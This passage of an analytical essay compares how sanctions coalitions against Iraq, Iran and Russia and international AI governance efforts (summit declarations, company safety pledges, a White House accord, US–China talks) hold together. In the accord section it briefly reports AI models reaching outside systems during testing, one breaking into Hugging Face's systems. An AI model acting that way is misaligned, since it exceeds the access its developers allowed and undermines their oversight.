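Under the oil-for-food programme, any member of the sanctions committee could put a contract on hold. By early 2002 the United States and Britain were holding up about $5 billion of goods, mostly because they feared that Iraq would put civilian equipment to military use. In 2001 the two governments proposed letting Iraq import any civilian item that was not on a list of goods with possible military uses, with the committee reviewing only the listed goods. They also wanted to bring Iraq's illicit oil trade with its neighbours under UN control.

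Russia threatened a veto, and the proposal lapsed that summer. The Council adopted the list the following May without the provisions on Iraq's neighbours. Before the vote, Washington had reportedly released its holds on Russian contracts worth several hundred million dollars.

Narrowing the controls therefore helped bring back the votes. Their return is also evidence against fatigue in the strict sense, because China, France and Russia had faced more requests over Iraq by 2002 than in 1999, but the current request was less burdensome. The list doesn't fully explain the change, since Russia had rejected much the same idea ten months earlier, before the attacks of 11 September 2001 improved its relations with Washington and before the United States released the contracts.

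The shorter list did much less to improve enforcement. Syria went on importing Iraqi oil until the American invasion in March 2003. The new rules addressed the complaints of governments that wanted to sell Iraq more civilian goods, but they did not affect Syria's profit, which came from buying Iraqi oil at a discount.

### Iran: a shrinking majority with changing voters

In July 2006 the Council demanded that Iran stop enriching uranium, and it then adopted four sets of sanctions.

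| Date | Resolution | Main additions | For–against–abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2006 | 1737 | Ban on supplies for enrichment, reprocessing and missiles; asset freezes | 15–0 |
| March 2007 | 1747 | Ban on Iranian arms exports; more asset freezes | 15–0 |
| March 2008 | 1803 | Travel bans; calls to inspect some cargo and watch Iranian banks | 14–0–1 |
| June 2010 | 1929 | Ban on selling Iran heavy weapons; ban on work on nuclear-capable ballistic missiles | 12–2–1 |

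The Security Council's membership changed between the votes on sanctions against Iran, because ten of its seats go to elected members that serve for two years. The fall in support therefore does not by itself show that the coalition lost patience as its demands grew. Brazil and Turkey, which voted no in 2010, and Lebanon, which abstained, had not been on the Council for any of the earlier votes. Like all UN members, they had been obliged to apply the earlier sanctions, but they gave other reasons for their votes. Three weeks before the 2010 vote, Brazil and Turkey had persuaded Iran to send part of its enriched uranium to Turkey in exchange for reactor fuel, and they wanted to give that deal a chance. Lebanon's cabinet was evenly split.

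Support from individual members rose and fell over successive votes. Indonesia voted for the 2007 sanctions and abstained a year later. Qatar cast the only vote against the original July 2006 demand, then voted for both sanctions resolutions that came up while it was on the Council.

The five permanent members supported all four resolutions, partly because the drafts avoided harming their interests. The 2006 resolution allowed Russia to continue building the nuclear power station at Bushehr, and none of the four stopped China from buying Iranian oil. In May 2010, during negotiations on the last resolution, Washington lifted its sanctions on Russia's state arms exporter.

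The lead state and its closest partners put the costlier demands outside the Council. A US law of December 2011 threatened to cut foreign banks off from the American financial system if they handled oil payments through Iran's central bank. In January 2012 the EU agreed to stop importing Iranian oil, but delayed the full ban until July, which helped Greece, Italy and Spain find other suppliers. The US law exempted countries that significantly reduced their purchases, but they had to requalify every 180 days. Twenty economies qualified, including China, India and Japan. Iran's oil exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day in 2011 to about 1.1 million in 2013.

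This arrangement resembles the treaties in Gilligan's model that set a separate limit for each state. Russia and China accepted a modest common minimum, the EU stopped buying Iranian oil entirely, and Asian buyers reduced their imports under threat.

### Snapback

In July 2015 Iran agreed with Germany and the five permanent members of the UN Security Council to limit its enrichment and accept closer inspection in return for relief from sanctions. The Council unanimously endorsed the deal in resolution 2231, which also created a way to restore UN sanctions, known as snapback. If a state taking part in the deal notified the Council that Iran was seriously in breach, the old sanctions would return unless the Council voted within 30 days to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so neither Russia nor China could block the return of sanctions alone. Snapback would expire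 in October 2025.

The United States left the deal in May 2018 and issued twelve demands, including an end to Iran's support for armed groups abroad. Its partners kept to the narrower goal they had agreed on. In August 2020, when Washington asked the Council to extend an arms embargo on Iran, only the Dominican Republic voted with it. Washington then tried to trigger snapback, and thirteen of the fifteen members objected that a state outside the deal had no right to do so.

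The EU forbade European companies to obey the new American sanctions of 2018, but they left Iran anyway because they feared losing access to American banks and customers. Judged by their effect on trade, these demands were among the most effective that Washington ever made of its partners, although almost no partner government had agreed to them.

Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback on 28 August 2025, seven weeks before the option to do so expired. By then Iran had been breaking the deal's limits for six years, and Israel and the United States had bombed its nuclear sites that June. On 19 September only four Security Council members voted to keep the sanctions lifted, and a later Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay also got four votes. The UN sanctions returned on 28 September.

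The effect of the restored UN sanctions on Iran is disputed. Russia, China and Iran argue that the European governments broke the nuclear deal themselves and so could not use its snapback procedure. Russia and China say the old resolutions no longer bind anyone, and as permanent members of the Security Council they can obstruct the committee and experts meant to oversee them. Snapback let three states restore sanctions without winning a new vote, but it couldn't make unwilling states carry them out.

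### Russia: twenty-one packages

The EU adopted its first package of sanctions over Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 and its sixth a hundred days later. By its own numbering, it passed nine packages in 2022, three each in 2023 and 2024, four in 2025 and two in the first eleven months of 2026. These counts leave out many smaller decisions. The Brussels Times' *EU condemns US waiver of Russia sanctions, warns of weakened global pressure* (2026) reports that Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief, told the European Parliament in October that the EU had adopted more than 30 rounds of Russia-related sanctions in 17 months.

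There is therefore little sign that the pace slowed after the first year, though members have taken longer to agree on recent packages. The twentieth, planned for February 2026, passed only on 23 April, as Ballesteros and Bacic (2026) report in *EU Passes Long-Delayed 20th Sanctions Package*. Hungary had held it up in a dispute over interrupted deliveries of Russian oil. Negotiators also spent nearly two months on the twenty-first, which they agreed on 23 July.

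The EU's economic sanctions on Russia lapse every six months unless all members agree to extend them. In December 2025 the Council of the EU extended them to 31 July 2026, as RBC-Ukraine reported in *EU extends economic sanctions on Russia through mid-2026* (2025). The EU's measures on occupied Crimea run for a year at a time. One government could therefore end most of the sanctions by refusing to renew them. None has done so, but Hungary threatened to in January 2025 and backed down after the European Commission gave it assurances about its energy supplies.

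The EU has since adopted two of its largest measures without requiring unanimity. In December 2025 it used emergency economic powers to freeze about €210 billion of Russian central bank assets indefinitely. Its law phasing out Russian gas also passed by majority, against the votes of Hungary and Slovakia.

Reluctant members have usually agreed to sanctions in exchange for an exemption. In 2022 the EU banned seaborne Russian crude but let Hungary, Slovakia and the Czech Republic keep importing Russian oil by pipeline. That year, Greece and other shipping states also got the Commission to drop a proposed ban on EU tankers carrying Russian oil to other countries.

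For several years, outsiders blamed Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, for most of the EU's difficulty in agreeing on sanctions against Russia. When he lost power in the spring of 2026, EU diplomats expected sanctions to pass more easily, as Jozwiak writes in *EU's 'Swiss Cheese' Russian Sanctions Package Exposes Persistent Divisions*. Instead, other members cut back the twenty-first package. Rudnik and Wiśniewska (2026), in *The EU’s twenty-first sanctions package against Russia*, an analysis for Poland's Centre for Eastern Studies, explain that governments could no longer rely on the Hungarian veto and had to defend their interests openly. Greece refused to stop its ships from carrying Russian liquefied natural gas (LNG), and Bulgaria blocked sanctions on Patriarch Kirill of Moscow. Mediterranean members that profit from Russian tourists prevented an entry ban on Russian soldiers.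 Hungary's veto had apparently hidden other members' objections and made the rest of the coalition look more willing than it was.

The fate of two proposed import restrictions suggests that members' agreement depended more on cost than on the number of earlier packages. The members rejected limits on Russian fish, of which the EU bought about €750 million in 2025. Portugal and Germany led the resistance, according to Rudnik and Wiśniewska; TU.no's *EU låser oljepristaket i ny sanksjonspakke mot Russland*, based on a Norwegian news agency's report, names Portugal and France. The members accepted a ban on metal ores, their purchases of which had fallen from €285 million before the invasion to €60 million in 2025. The European Commission's *EU adopts 21st package of sanctions against Russia* (2026) describes the ban as locking in a change of suppliers that had already happened, which makes it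 shallow in the sense used by Downs and his co-authors.

Greece's exemption lasts one year. The Commission says it is "subject to renewal", but diplomats told Reuters (2026) that renewal would be automatic. One said that the other members had shown solidarity with Greece and expected the same from it in future. The exemption amounts to a side payment in exchange for future support, and it may make Greece easier to persuade next time. But other members can also see that a veto threat can win an exemption.

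### The oil price cap

In June 2022 the EU decided to stop its companies from insuring Russian oil shipments to any country. The United States feared that this would take too much oil off the market, and the G7 countries, the EU and Australia adopted a softer rule in December. Western firms could still ship and insure Russian crude if the buyer paid no more than $60 a barrel. Poland had wanted a cap of about half that, and Greece, Cyprus and Malta a higher one.

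The EU's rules provided for a review every two months, but lowering the cap required unanimity, and it stayed at $60 for more than two and a half years. Meanwhile, Russia bought old tankers and insured them elsewhere. Reuters' *EU's new Russia sanctions aim for more effective oil price cap* (2025) called the limit "largely ineffective". In July 2025 the EU agreed to replace it with a cap that adjusts automatically to stay 15 percent below the average market price. The cap fell to $47.60 in September 2025 and to $44.10 in February 2026. Britain and several other partners followed the EU in lowering it, but the United States did not.

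The automatic rule made it easier to lower the cap when prices fell, but it worked against the coalition when they rose. In 2026 war between the United States and Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, and the price of Russia's main export crude peaked at about $120 a barrel before falling below $65 in June, according to The Moscow Times (2026). Even an average price of $65 would have raised the cap to about $55. Members that wanted to keep it at $44.10 now needed every member's agreement quickly. This probably strengthened Greece's bargaining position, since its LNG exemption was the last obstacle to the twenty-first package, which froze the cap until July 2027.

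Enforcement is a separate problem. By April 2026 the EU had blacklisted 632 ships of Russia's "shadow fleet", and its members added 41 more in July. Defence24 (2026) observed that many of the 632 still operated beyond the EU's effective control, so the members' willingness to list ships is a poor guide to how much oil the measures stop. The twentieth package included a legal basis for a full ban on maritime services for Russian oil, but only for future use and in coordination with the G7, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens sanctions on Russia's 'shadow fleet,' energy trade loopholes*. Coordination protects European shippers from losing business to other members of the price cap coalition, but it also lets one large partner delay the ban.

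### After the American reversal

In July 2026 the White House formally backed a bill named after the late Senator Lindsey Graham (Office of Management and Budget, *Statement of Administration Policy*, 2026). President Trump signed it in September. The law authorized tariffs of up to 100 percent on the five largest buyers of Russian crude oil or gas, but Trump waived most of it on 16 October, days before it took effect. According to China Daily's *Trump waives some Russia-related sanctions, tariffs* (2026), he had just agreed with Moscow that Russia would release more diesel onto the world market, and he wanted lower fuel prices before the midterm elections.

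Kallas called the waiver "regrettable", but the EU did not relax its own sanctions. On 23 November the Commission proposed a twenty-second package. According to Xinhua's *European Commission proposes 22nd round of sanctions against Russia* (2026), it would cut about 60 more Russian banks off from SWIFT, the messaging system banks use for international payments, and bar EU companies from building or repairing Russian energy infrastructure. It would also ban all tankers insured in Russia and revive the entry ban on Russian former combatants that members had put off in July. Member governments were still negotiating over the package in early December, and its final contents will be better evidence of their willingness to tighten sanctions than the proposal is.

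American reversals may have discouraged the allies that restrict chip exports to China, but so far they have not ended European willingness to tighten sanctions on Russia. Most EU governments see Russia as a direct threat and would want sanctions whatever Washington did. In practice, the Commission now proposes new demands in Washington's place. The American change did more damage to enforcement. Rudnik and Wiśniewska write that by suspending penalties on foreign firms that break American restrictions, Washington let Russia build new payment channels through Central Asia, the Gulf and Hong Kong and reduce its transaction costs.

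### Costs, exemptions, endings and goals

| | Iraq | Iran | Russia (EU measures) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to partners | Rose as debts and oil contracts stayed frozen | Low under UN rules, high after the 2012 oil measures | Highest for energy; later demands hit particular industries |
| Exemptions | Tolerated oil trade with Jordan | Temporary, in return for buying less oil | Pipeline oil, LNG shipping |
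| How measures end | A new Council vote | Relief in 2015, reversible by snapback | Most lapse without unanimous renewal |
| End goal | Disarmament in the text, a new government in American statements | Verified limits on enrichment | An end to the war and a "just and lasting peace" |

The sanctions that were hardest to lift did not keep their supporters longest. States that wanted the Iraqi embargo changed could not vote it down, so they abstained and did little to stop smuggling. EU governments that dislike the sanctions on Russia can threaten to let them lapse every six months, and they have used that threat to bargain for exemptions instead of leaving. A regular chance to reject the sanctions may therefore help a coalition last, as Koremenos's work on treaty duration would suggest. However, Hungary and Greece also receive money and market access from the EU, whose courts can penalize them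 for breaking its law, while Syria had nothing comparable to lose.

Exemptions did the least damage when they expired and countries had to make further concessions to renew them. Buyers of Iranian oil, for example, had to cut their purchases again to keep their exemptions. By contrast, the EU described its 2022 exemption for pipeline oil as temporary but set no end date, and Hungary and Slovakia were still using it four years later.

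A clear goal made it possible to lift the sanctions on Iran, but they stayed lifted only while the lead state accepted the result. The EU says it won't lift its sanctions on Russia until Russia stops the war and Ukraine has a just and lasting peace. Everyone will be able to see whether the fighting has stopped, but the members may disagree about whether the peace is just. If they do, any one of them could end the sanctions early by blocking a renewal.

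The Russian packages also allow a rough test of fatigue, because the same governments have faced repeated demands. If the demands were wearing them out, they should start objecting to things they once accepted. Greece, however, defended its shipping in both the sixth package and the twenty-first. Bulgaria's defence of the patriarch in 2026 may not be a new position, since Bulgaria had no need to object in 2022, when Hungary kept him off the list. Bulgaria has also changed governments several times since then.

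## The AI summits, text by text

Between November 2023 and February 2026, governments held four summits on AI, and each ended with a declaration. A signature is weak evidence of what a government would give up, because a government can sign a declaration and change nothing at home. A vote for EU sanctions, by contrast, usually closes a market to some country's exporters. The declarations are still useful to compare because the texts are public and many of the same governments have considered all four, so a reader can follow what each host asked for and who agreed.

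### Four declarations

Britain held the first summit at Bletchley Park. South Korea hosted the second with Britain's help, and France hosted the third. India hosted the fourth, the first in the Global South (Nolan 2026, *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*).

| | Bletchley, November 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 | Paris, February 2025 | New Delhi, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
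| Endorsers | 28 countries and the EU | Leaders: 10 countries and the EU. Ministers: 27 countries and the EU | About 60 countries and organisations | 87 countries, the EU and a UN fund |
| Severe risk | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Help with chemical or biological weapons; models that evade human oversight | None named | None named |
| Specific duties for governments | None | Work on shared risk thresholds; link up safety institutes | None | None |
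| Deadline | Meet again in 2024 | Threshold proposals before the Paris summit | None | None |
| Notable refusals | None | China | United States, Britain | None |

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) warns that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm, whether deliberate or accidental, and singles out cybersecurity and biotechnology. Its signatories agree only to study the risks together and to build their own "risk-based policies", which may differ from country to country. China signed it, and New Zealand joined a year later.

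On the second day of the Bletchley summit, a smaller group met without China. *Safety Testing* (2023), the British chair's statement, lists ten countries and the EU alongside companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. They agreed it was important for governments and developers to work together to test new models. Six months later, the same eleven governments signed the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024) and the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (Office of the President of the Republic of Korea, 2024). Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reported that these governments would launch an international network of safety institutes, the state bodies that test AI models. The summits therefore had a keen core within a wider membership from the start, much as Downs and his co-authors recommend,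 but the core never wrote a rule that latecomers had to accept.

Ministers from a larger group met in Seoul the next day. According to the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), 27 countries and the EU signed their statement. It went further than the leaders' text, naming capabilities that could pose severe risks, such as meaningful help to a terrorist who wants a biological weapon. The ministers also hoped to develop proposals on risk thresholds, the levels of danger that call for action, in time for the Paris summit. This was the most specific request made to governments at any of the four summits.

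The Paris statement set no thresholds. It praised the first two summits for advancing cooperation on safety, but its signatories only "note" the voluntary commitments made there. Most of it concerned access to AI, jobs, energy use and sustainability. The Week's *88 countries, organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) puts the number of signatories at 61 and groups Paris with the earlier meetings that stressed frontier risks. The statement's wording doesn't support that grouping, since it shows that the subject had already changed by February 2025.

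The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris statement, for nearly opposite reasons. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that heavy regulation could kill a transformative industry. The British government said the statement gave too little practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security.

The New Delhi text, reproduced in the Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), dropped almost all discussion of danger. The word "risk" appears 18 times in the Bletchley text and never in the New Delhi text, which also omits "safety", "harm" and "frontier" but uses "voluntary" ten times. One sentence seems to be adapted from the Bletchley text. In 2023, governments affirmed that deepening their understanding of "these potential risks" was "especially urgent". In 2026, they noted that deepening their understanding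 of "the potential security aspects" of AI "remains important".

A wide range of governments could sign that text. The embassy's list of signatories includes the United States, Britain, China, Russia and Iran. Sources disagree slightly on the total, partly because some governments joined late. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*, an Indian government reference page, gives 91 countries and organisations.

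### What the companies promised

The summits asked more of companies than of governments. In Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four joined later. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit and to state in it when a model's severe risks would become intolerable. Each also committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below that threshold. On paper, this is the deepest demand in the series, because a company that kept the promise could lose a product on which it had spent billions.

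METR, an American research group that evaluates AI models, counted 12 published frameworks among the 20 companies in 2025. The eight without one included Mistral of France, Samsung and all three Chinese signatories. Sixty percent is a decent rate for a promise with no penalty, but publishing a framework is the easy part. Each company sets its own thresholds, and nobody else has the authority to decide that a model has crossed one.

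The companies also rewrote their promises as competition grew. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause allowing it to adjust its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause training unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind. Drezner's work on sanctions would predict both changes, since each firm feared that its rivals would not hold back. When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 before publishing a full safety report, 60 British parliamentarians used an open letter, about the strongest remedy available, to accuse it of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google denied the accusation.

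The promise to publish a framework lasted better where legislators adopted it. California has required the largest frontier developers to publish one since January 2026, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI includes a similar provision.

Companies were asked for much less at New Delhi. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) covers the two voluntary New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. One is to share anonymised data on how people use AI, to help governments plan for changes in work. The other is to test models better in different languages and cultural settings. Both are useful, but neither concerns thresholds or withholding a model.

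The next substantial pledge came from a single government. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a two-page text known as both the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*.

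According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the text describes four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it does what its developers intend) during training and use
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an outside auditor or evaluator who checks them again
- an independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes the problems

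None of the four obliges a company to hold a model back, so the accord is shallower than the Seoul commitments on that point. It goes further on verification, because Seoul left companies to judge themselves. The accord departs more from some companies' existing practices than from others'. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had safety teams long before it, and outside groups had tested some of their models.

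The accord has no enforcement mechanism. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball takes the phrase "morally binding" from Trump, who praised the industry's "self-policing". Londono (2026), writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomed a path toward self-regulation in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* but said it left other questions unanswered.

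But the accord soon acquired a schedule, which the summits have lacked. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reported on 4 October that the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission would lead a new government body on AI. The body adopted a charter within two weeks, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). On 3 December it published dates, which *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards in place and will aim to hold the first board review. There is still no date by which an auditor must finish. The companies went from principles to a schedule in about nine weeks, while the governments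 that met in Seoul let their one deadline pass.

All six companies had also signed the Seoul commitments and published frameworks. If repeated requests made companies less willing to agree to new ones, these six should have been among the least willing. The comparison is somewhat biased in their favour, because companies that had ignored the Seoul commitments were unlikely to volunteer in Washington. Microsoft and Amazon had also published frameworks but did not sign in Washington.

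In the months before the accord, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all disclosed that their models had reached outside systems during testing. Duball traces the push for new safety measures to one such case, in which an OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

### The summits on military AI

A separate series of summits deals with AI in warfare, which the four main summits leave aside. The Netherlands started it at The Hague, and its texts became more detailed each time.

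| | Text | Endorsements | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | 61 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 of 85 attending | No | No |

The Call to Action invited states to develop national policies and share what they learned. The Blueprint for Action added more specific principles, including that people must stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Pathways to Action set out 20 principles and asked states to keep clear chains of command over AI-enabled weapons, test them rigorously, and share information about national oversight where security allowed.

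This looks more like fatigue than anything in the main series, because the requests grew and support then fell by more than 40 percent. But China dropped out at the second request, which is early for fatigue. The United States refused at A Coruña after a change of government, and delegates there blamed strained relations between Washington and Europe. The absence of China and the United States probably deterred others, since a country with a middle-sized army has little reason to accept limits that the two largest military powers have declined. Governments could also take the subject to the UN General Assembly, which voted 159 to 2 in December 2024 to begin its own discussion of military AI.

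The demands became more specific over the same period, so some governments may have objected to the content of the third text rather than to being asked a third time. A list of which states endorsed each text could help distinguish these explanations. The case for fatigue would be stronger if states that had signed both earlier texts refused more often than states taking part for the first time at A Coruña.

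### Exhaustion or dilution

In the main series, the demands rose from Bletchley to Seoul and then fell, while participation roughly tripled. Of the 28 countries that signed at Bletchley, all but Nigeria and Türkiye are on the embassy's list for New Delhi. This suggests that the coalition did not exhaust its members.

That figure proves little by itself, since the New Delhi text required nothing that a tired government would object to. The individual refusals are more informative. China signed the first text, skipped the second, and signed the third and fourth. The United States refused the Paris text, which required less than the Seoul text it had signed nine months earlier, and then endorsed the New Delhi text. Britain objected in Paris that the text did too little. Partner fatigue predicts none of these patterns. The earlier texts had also required almost nothing of governments, so partners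 had little reason to be tired.

Four other explanations fit better, though they overlap.

Each host writes most of the text and chooses its subject. Britain called its meeting a safety summit, France held an action summit, where it announced €109 billion of investment in French AI, and India held an impact summit. The draft that member governments received on 10 February, in the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), already contained the Sanskrit motto about welfare for all that opens the New Delhi declaration. The Seoul summit also fits this explanation, because Britain was still co-host when the texts were at their most demanding. Of the four explanations, this one best accounts for the timing of the change.

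The American and British positions also changed. Trump had been in office for three weeks when Vance spoke in Paris. Days after the summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. At New Delhi, the head of the American delegation, Michael Kratsios, said the United States "totally" rejected global governance of AI. These changes explain why Washington refused the Paris text and could accept an emptier one at New Delhi. They explain the wording of the Paris text less well, since the French draft was already mild before the Americans turned it down.

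The American change was not a steady retreat from safety either. In May 2026 the Commerce Department signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change of approach. In August the White House met the leading companies about a voluntary framework for reviewing models but did not publish its terms, according to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). The United States might have wanted more from the New Delhi summit if it had taken place in October instead of February, although a government that prefers private arrangements with its own companies may not want a summit text at all.

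A third explanation is who was invited. In the voting models, adding less willing members moves the common rule toward what they prefer. Most of the 87 countries at New Delhi build no frontier models, and affordable access to AI matters more to them than a threshold for withholding it. The declaration addresses access first. But a larger group doesn't by itself produce a weaker text. In Seoul, 27 ministers signed a more specific statement on severe risk than 11 leaders had the day before, and at Bletchley a group that included China, Kenya and Saudi Arabia accepted the word "catastrophic".

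A wider membership could even have helped. In the ozone agreement, poorer states took on obligations in return for money and extra time. At New Delhi, the countries with the AI models might have offered access in exchange for commitments on safety. Instead, the declaration "takes note" of a voluntary charter on access and requires nothing in return, so it contains no firm commitment on either access or safety.

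Finally, the pledges had no body to follow them up. In Paris, no secretariat asked what had become of the threshold proposals, and no one had to explain why there were none. The only product of Bletchley that has kept to a schedule is the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence on AI risks by a panel of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. A second edition appeared just before the New Delhi summit. The panel assesses the science, as the ozone panels do, but governments don't have to reconsider their commitments in response. The lack of a follow-up body probably didn't cause the summits to change subject, but it let governments do so without consequences.

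Fatigue among the guests could still have shaped the Paris and New Delhi texts, which would look the same whether the hosts had lost interest in severe risk or had learned privately that their guests had. Britain's complaint in Paris suggests that at least one of the earliest and most active members wanted more.

### Geneva, June 2027

Switzerland will host the fifth summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. Unlike the Bletchley text, the 2026 New Delhi declaration doesn't mention a next meeting, so it gives Geneva no task. Several authors have proposed ways to reform the series, and the United States and China have a separate channel, but the declaration doesn't commit the Geneva summit to either.

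The gaps between summits have lengthened from about six and a half months to almost nine, then twelve, and now sixteen. Longer gaps leave more time to prepare, and the leading companies will have released several new generations of models in the meantime.

The Geneva summit will also help show which explanation for the earlier decline is right. Switzerland, the host, signed the Bletchley declaration and the ministers' statement in Seoul. If it brings back the language on severe risk and most governments accept it, earlier hosts probably chose to leave it out. If governments that signed such language in 2023 refuse Switzerland's proposal, and it would place no new burden on them, the evidence for fatigue will be stronger than any in the first four texts.

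## AI agreements among smaller groups of states

As the AI summits grew larger and their demands weaker, some governments pursued agreements in smaller groups. The United States and China, whose companies build nearly all of the most capable models, agreed to talk and to warn each other of serious incidents. Leaders and ministers from 21 other countries, where few frontier models are built, called for mandatory testing of those models. Governments in Pax Silica, a US-led group, cooperate on supplies for the AI industry.

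| | US–China talks | 21-country call | Pax Silica |
|---|---|---|---|
| First demand | Human control of nuclear launches, then talks and warnings | Testing of frontier models before release | Cooperation on minerals, chips and investment |
| Who would have to change their conduct | Hardly anyone | Mainly American companies | Hardly anyone |
| What members get | Tariff cuts and a longer trade truce, agreed at the same meeting | Nothing specific | Investment and closer trade ties |
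| Event beforehand | AI models breaking into outside systems | The same | Chinese limits on rare-earth exports |
| Who is missing | Everyone else | United States, China, Britain, France, Japan, India | China |

### The United States and China

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to start government talks on AI, and delegations met in Geneva the following May. The Americans raised Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American technology restrictions. The two sides did not hold a second round before Biden left office, but in Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

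That demand was shallow, since the United States had already made the same commitment in its 2022 nuclear policy review. Still, China had declined two months earlier to endorse the Blueprint for Action on military AI, which contained the same principle. China may have disliked other parts of the Blueprint, and it may also find limits easier to accept in a meeting of two equals than at a conference organised by American allies.

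Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), he and Xi Jinping agreed to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". A Fudan University commentary (2026) credited the meeting with giving AI a more pragmatic place in their dialogue. Specialists in the Stanford DigiChina forum *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were less sure that the new consultation channels would achieve much.

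By July the United States and China were planning official talks on AI. Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese commentators thought Washington wanted the talks because it feared losing ground, particularly after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, on 17 July. This explanation flatters Beijing, but the partnerships matter for later bargaining because China, like the United States, could build its own coalition if the talks failed.

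China and the United States held talks on AI in New York on 20 September, during trade negotiations. Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the delegations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called this the two countries' first AI dialogue under their trade consultation mechanism. They had already met about AI in Geneva in 2024.

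Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, and each government published its own list of results. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists AI seventh of eight items. The two sides would set up a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, hold the next exchange in November 2026 and establish a channel for "AI incidents". The ministry added that the two militaries would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

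*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American and Chinese wordings, which are almost the same. The American version has "Super Intelligence (SI)" wherever the Chinese version has "AI", and it puts the next exchange "by" November instead of "in" November. The White House said that both sides had agreed to use Trump's term (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), but the Chinese ministry did not use it.

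The two governments also describe the purpose of the talks a little differently. Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026) quotes Foreign Minister Wang Yi saying the leaders would jointly prevent the "misuse and abuse" of AI, which suggests harm done by people. In November Bessent stressed preventing misunderstandings and giving prompt warning of serious incidents, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. This is weak evidence that their priorities differ, since Chinese negotiators have also discussed models that escape human control.

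The U.S.-China AI dialogue appears to have met once, in New York, a few days before the leaders formally established it. On 17 November the second session was still to come, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A week later, a caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still gave November as the date. By early December neither government had reported holding the second session. Nor had either explained who would staff the incident channel, what would count as an incident or what would happen after an alert.

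Trump and Xi met again on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Trump told NBC that they had discussed super intelligence and thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that "we didn't get into the definition". BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) also quotes him as opposing, the same day, any strong regulation meant to suppress the technology: "Frankly, I won't allow that."

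The next day Bessent told CNBC about a more specific understanding on the armed forces, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He described its scope in three ways. Humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", and no "major military operation" should begin without a human being. A patrol boat's gun that picks its own targets would break the broadest rule and comply with the narrowest. An officer who approves a computer's recommendation after a two-second glance might satisfy all three.

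These accounts of Shenzhen come from American interviews. In late November, Udinmwen (2026) wrote in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the military understanding would work. The subject has widened since Lima from nuclear weapons to military operations in general. The commitments are probably not much deeper, because neither government has named a weapon or practice it would give up, and there is no verification.

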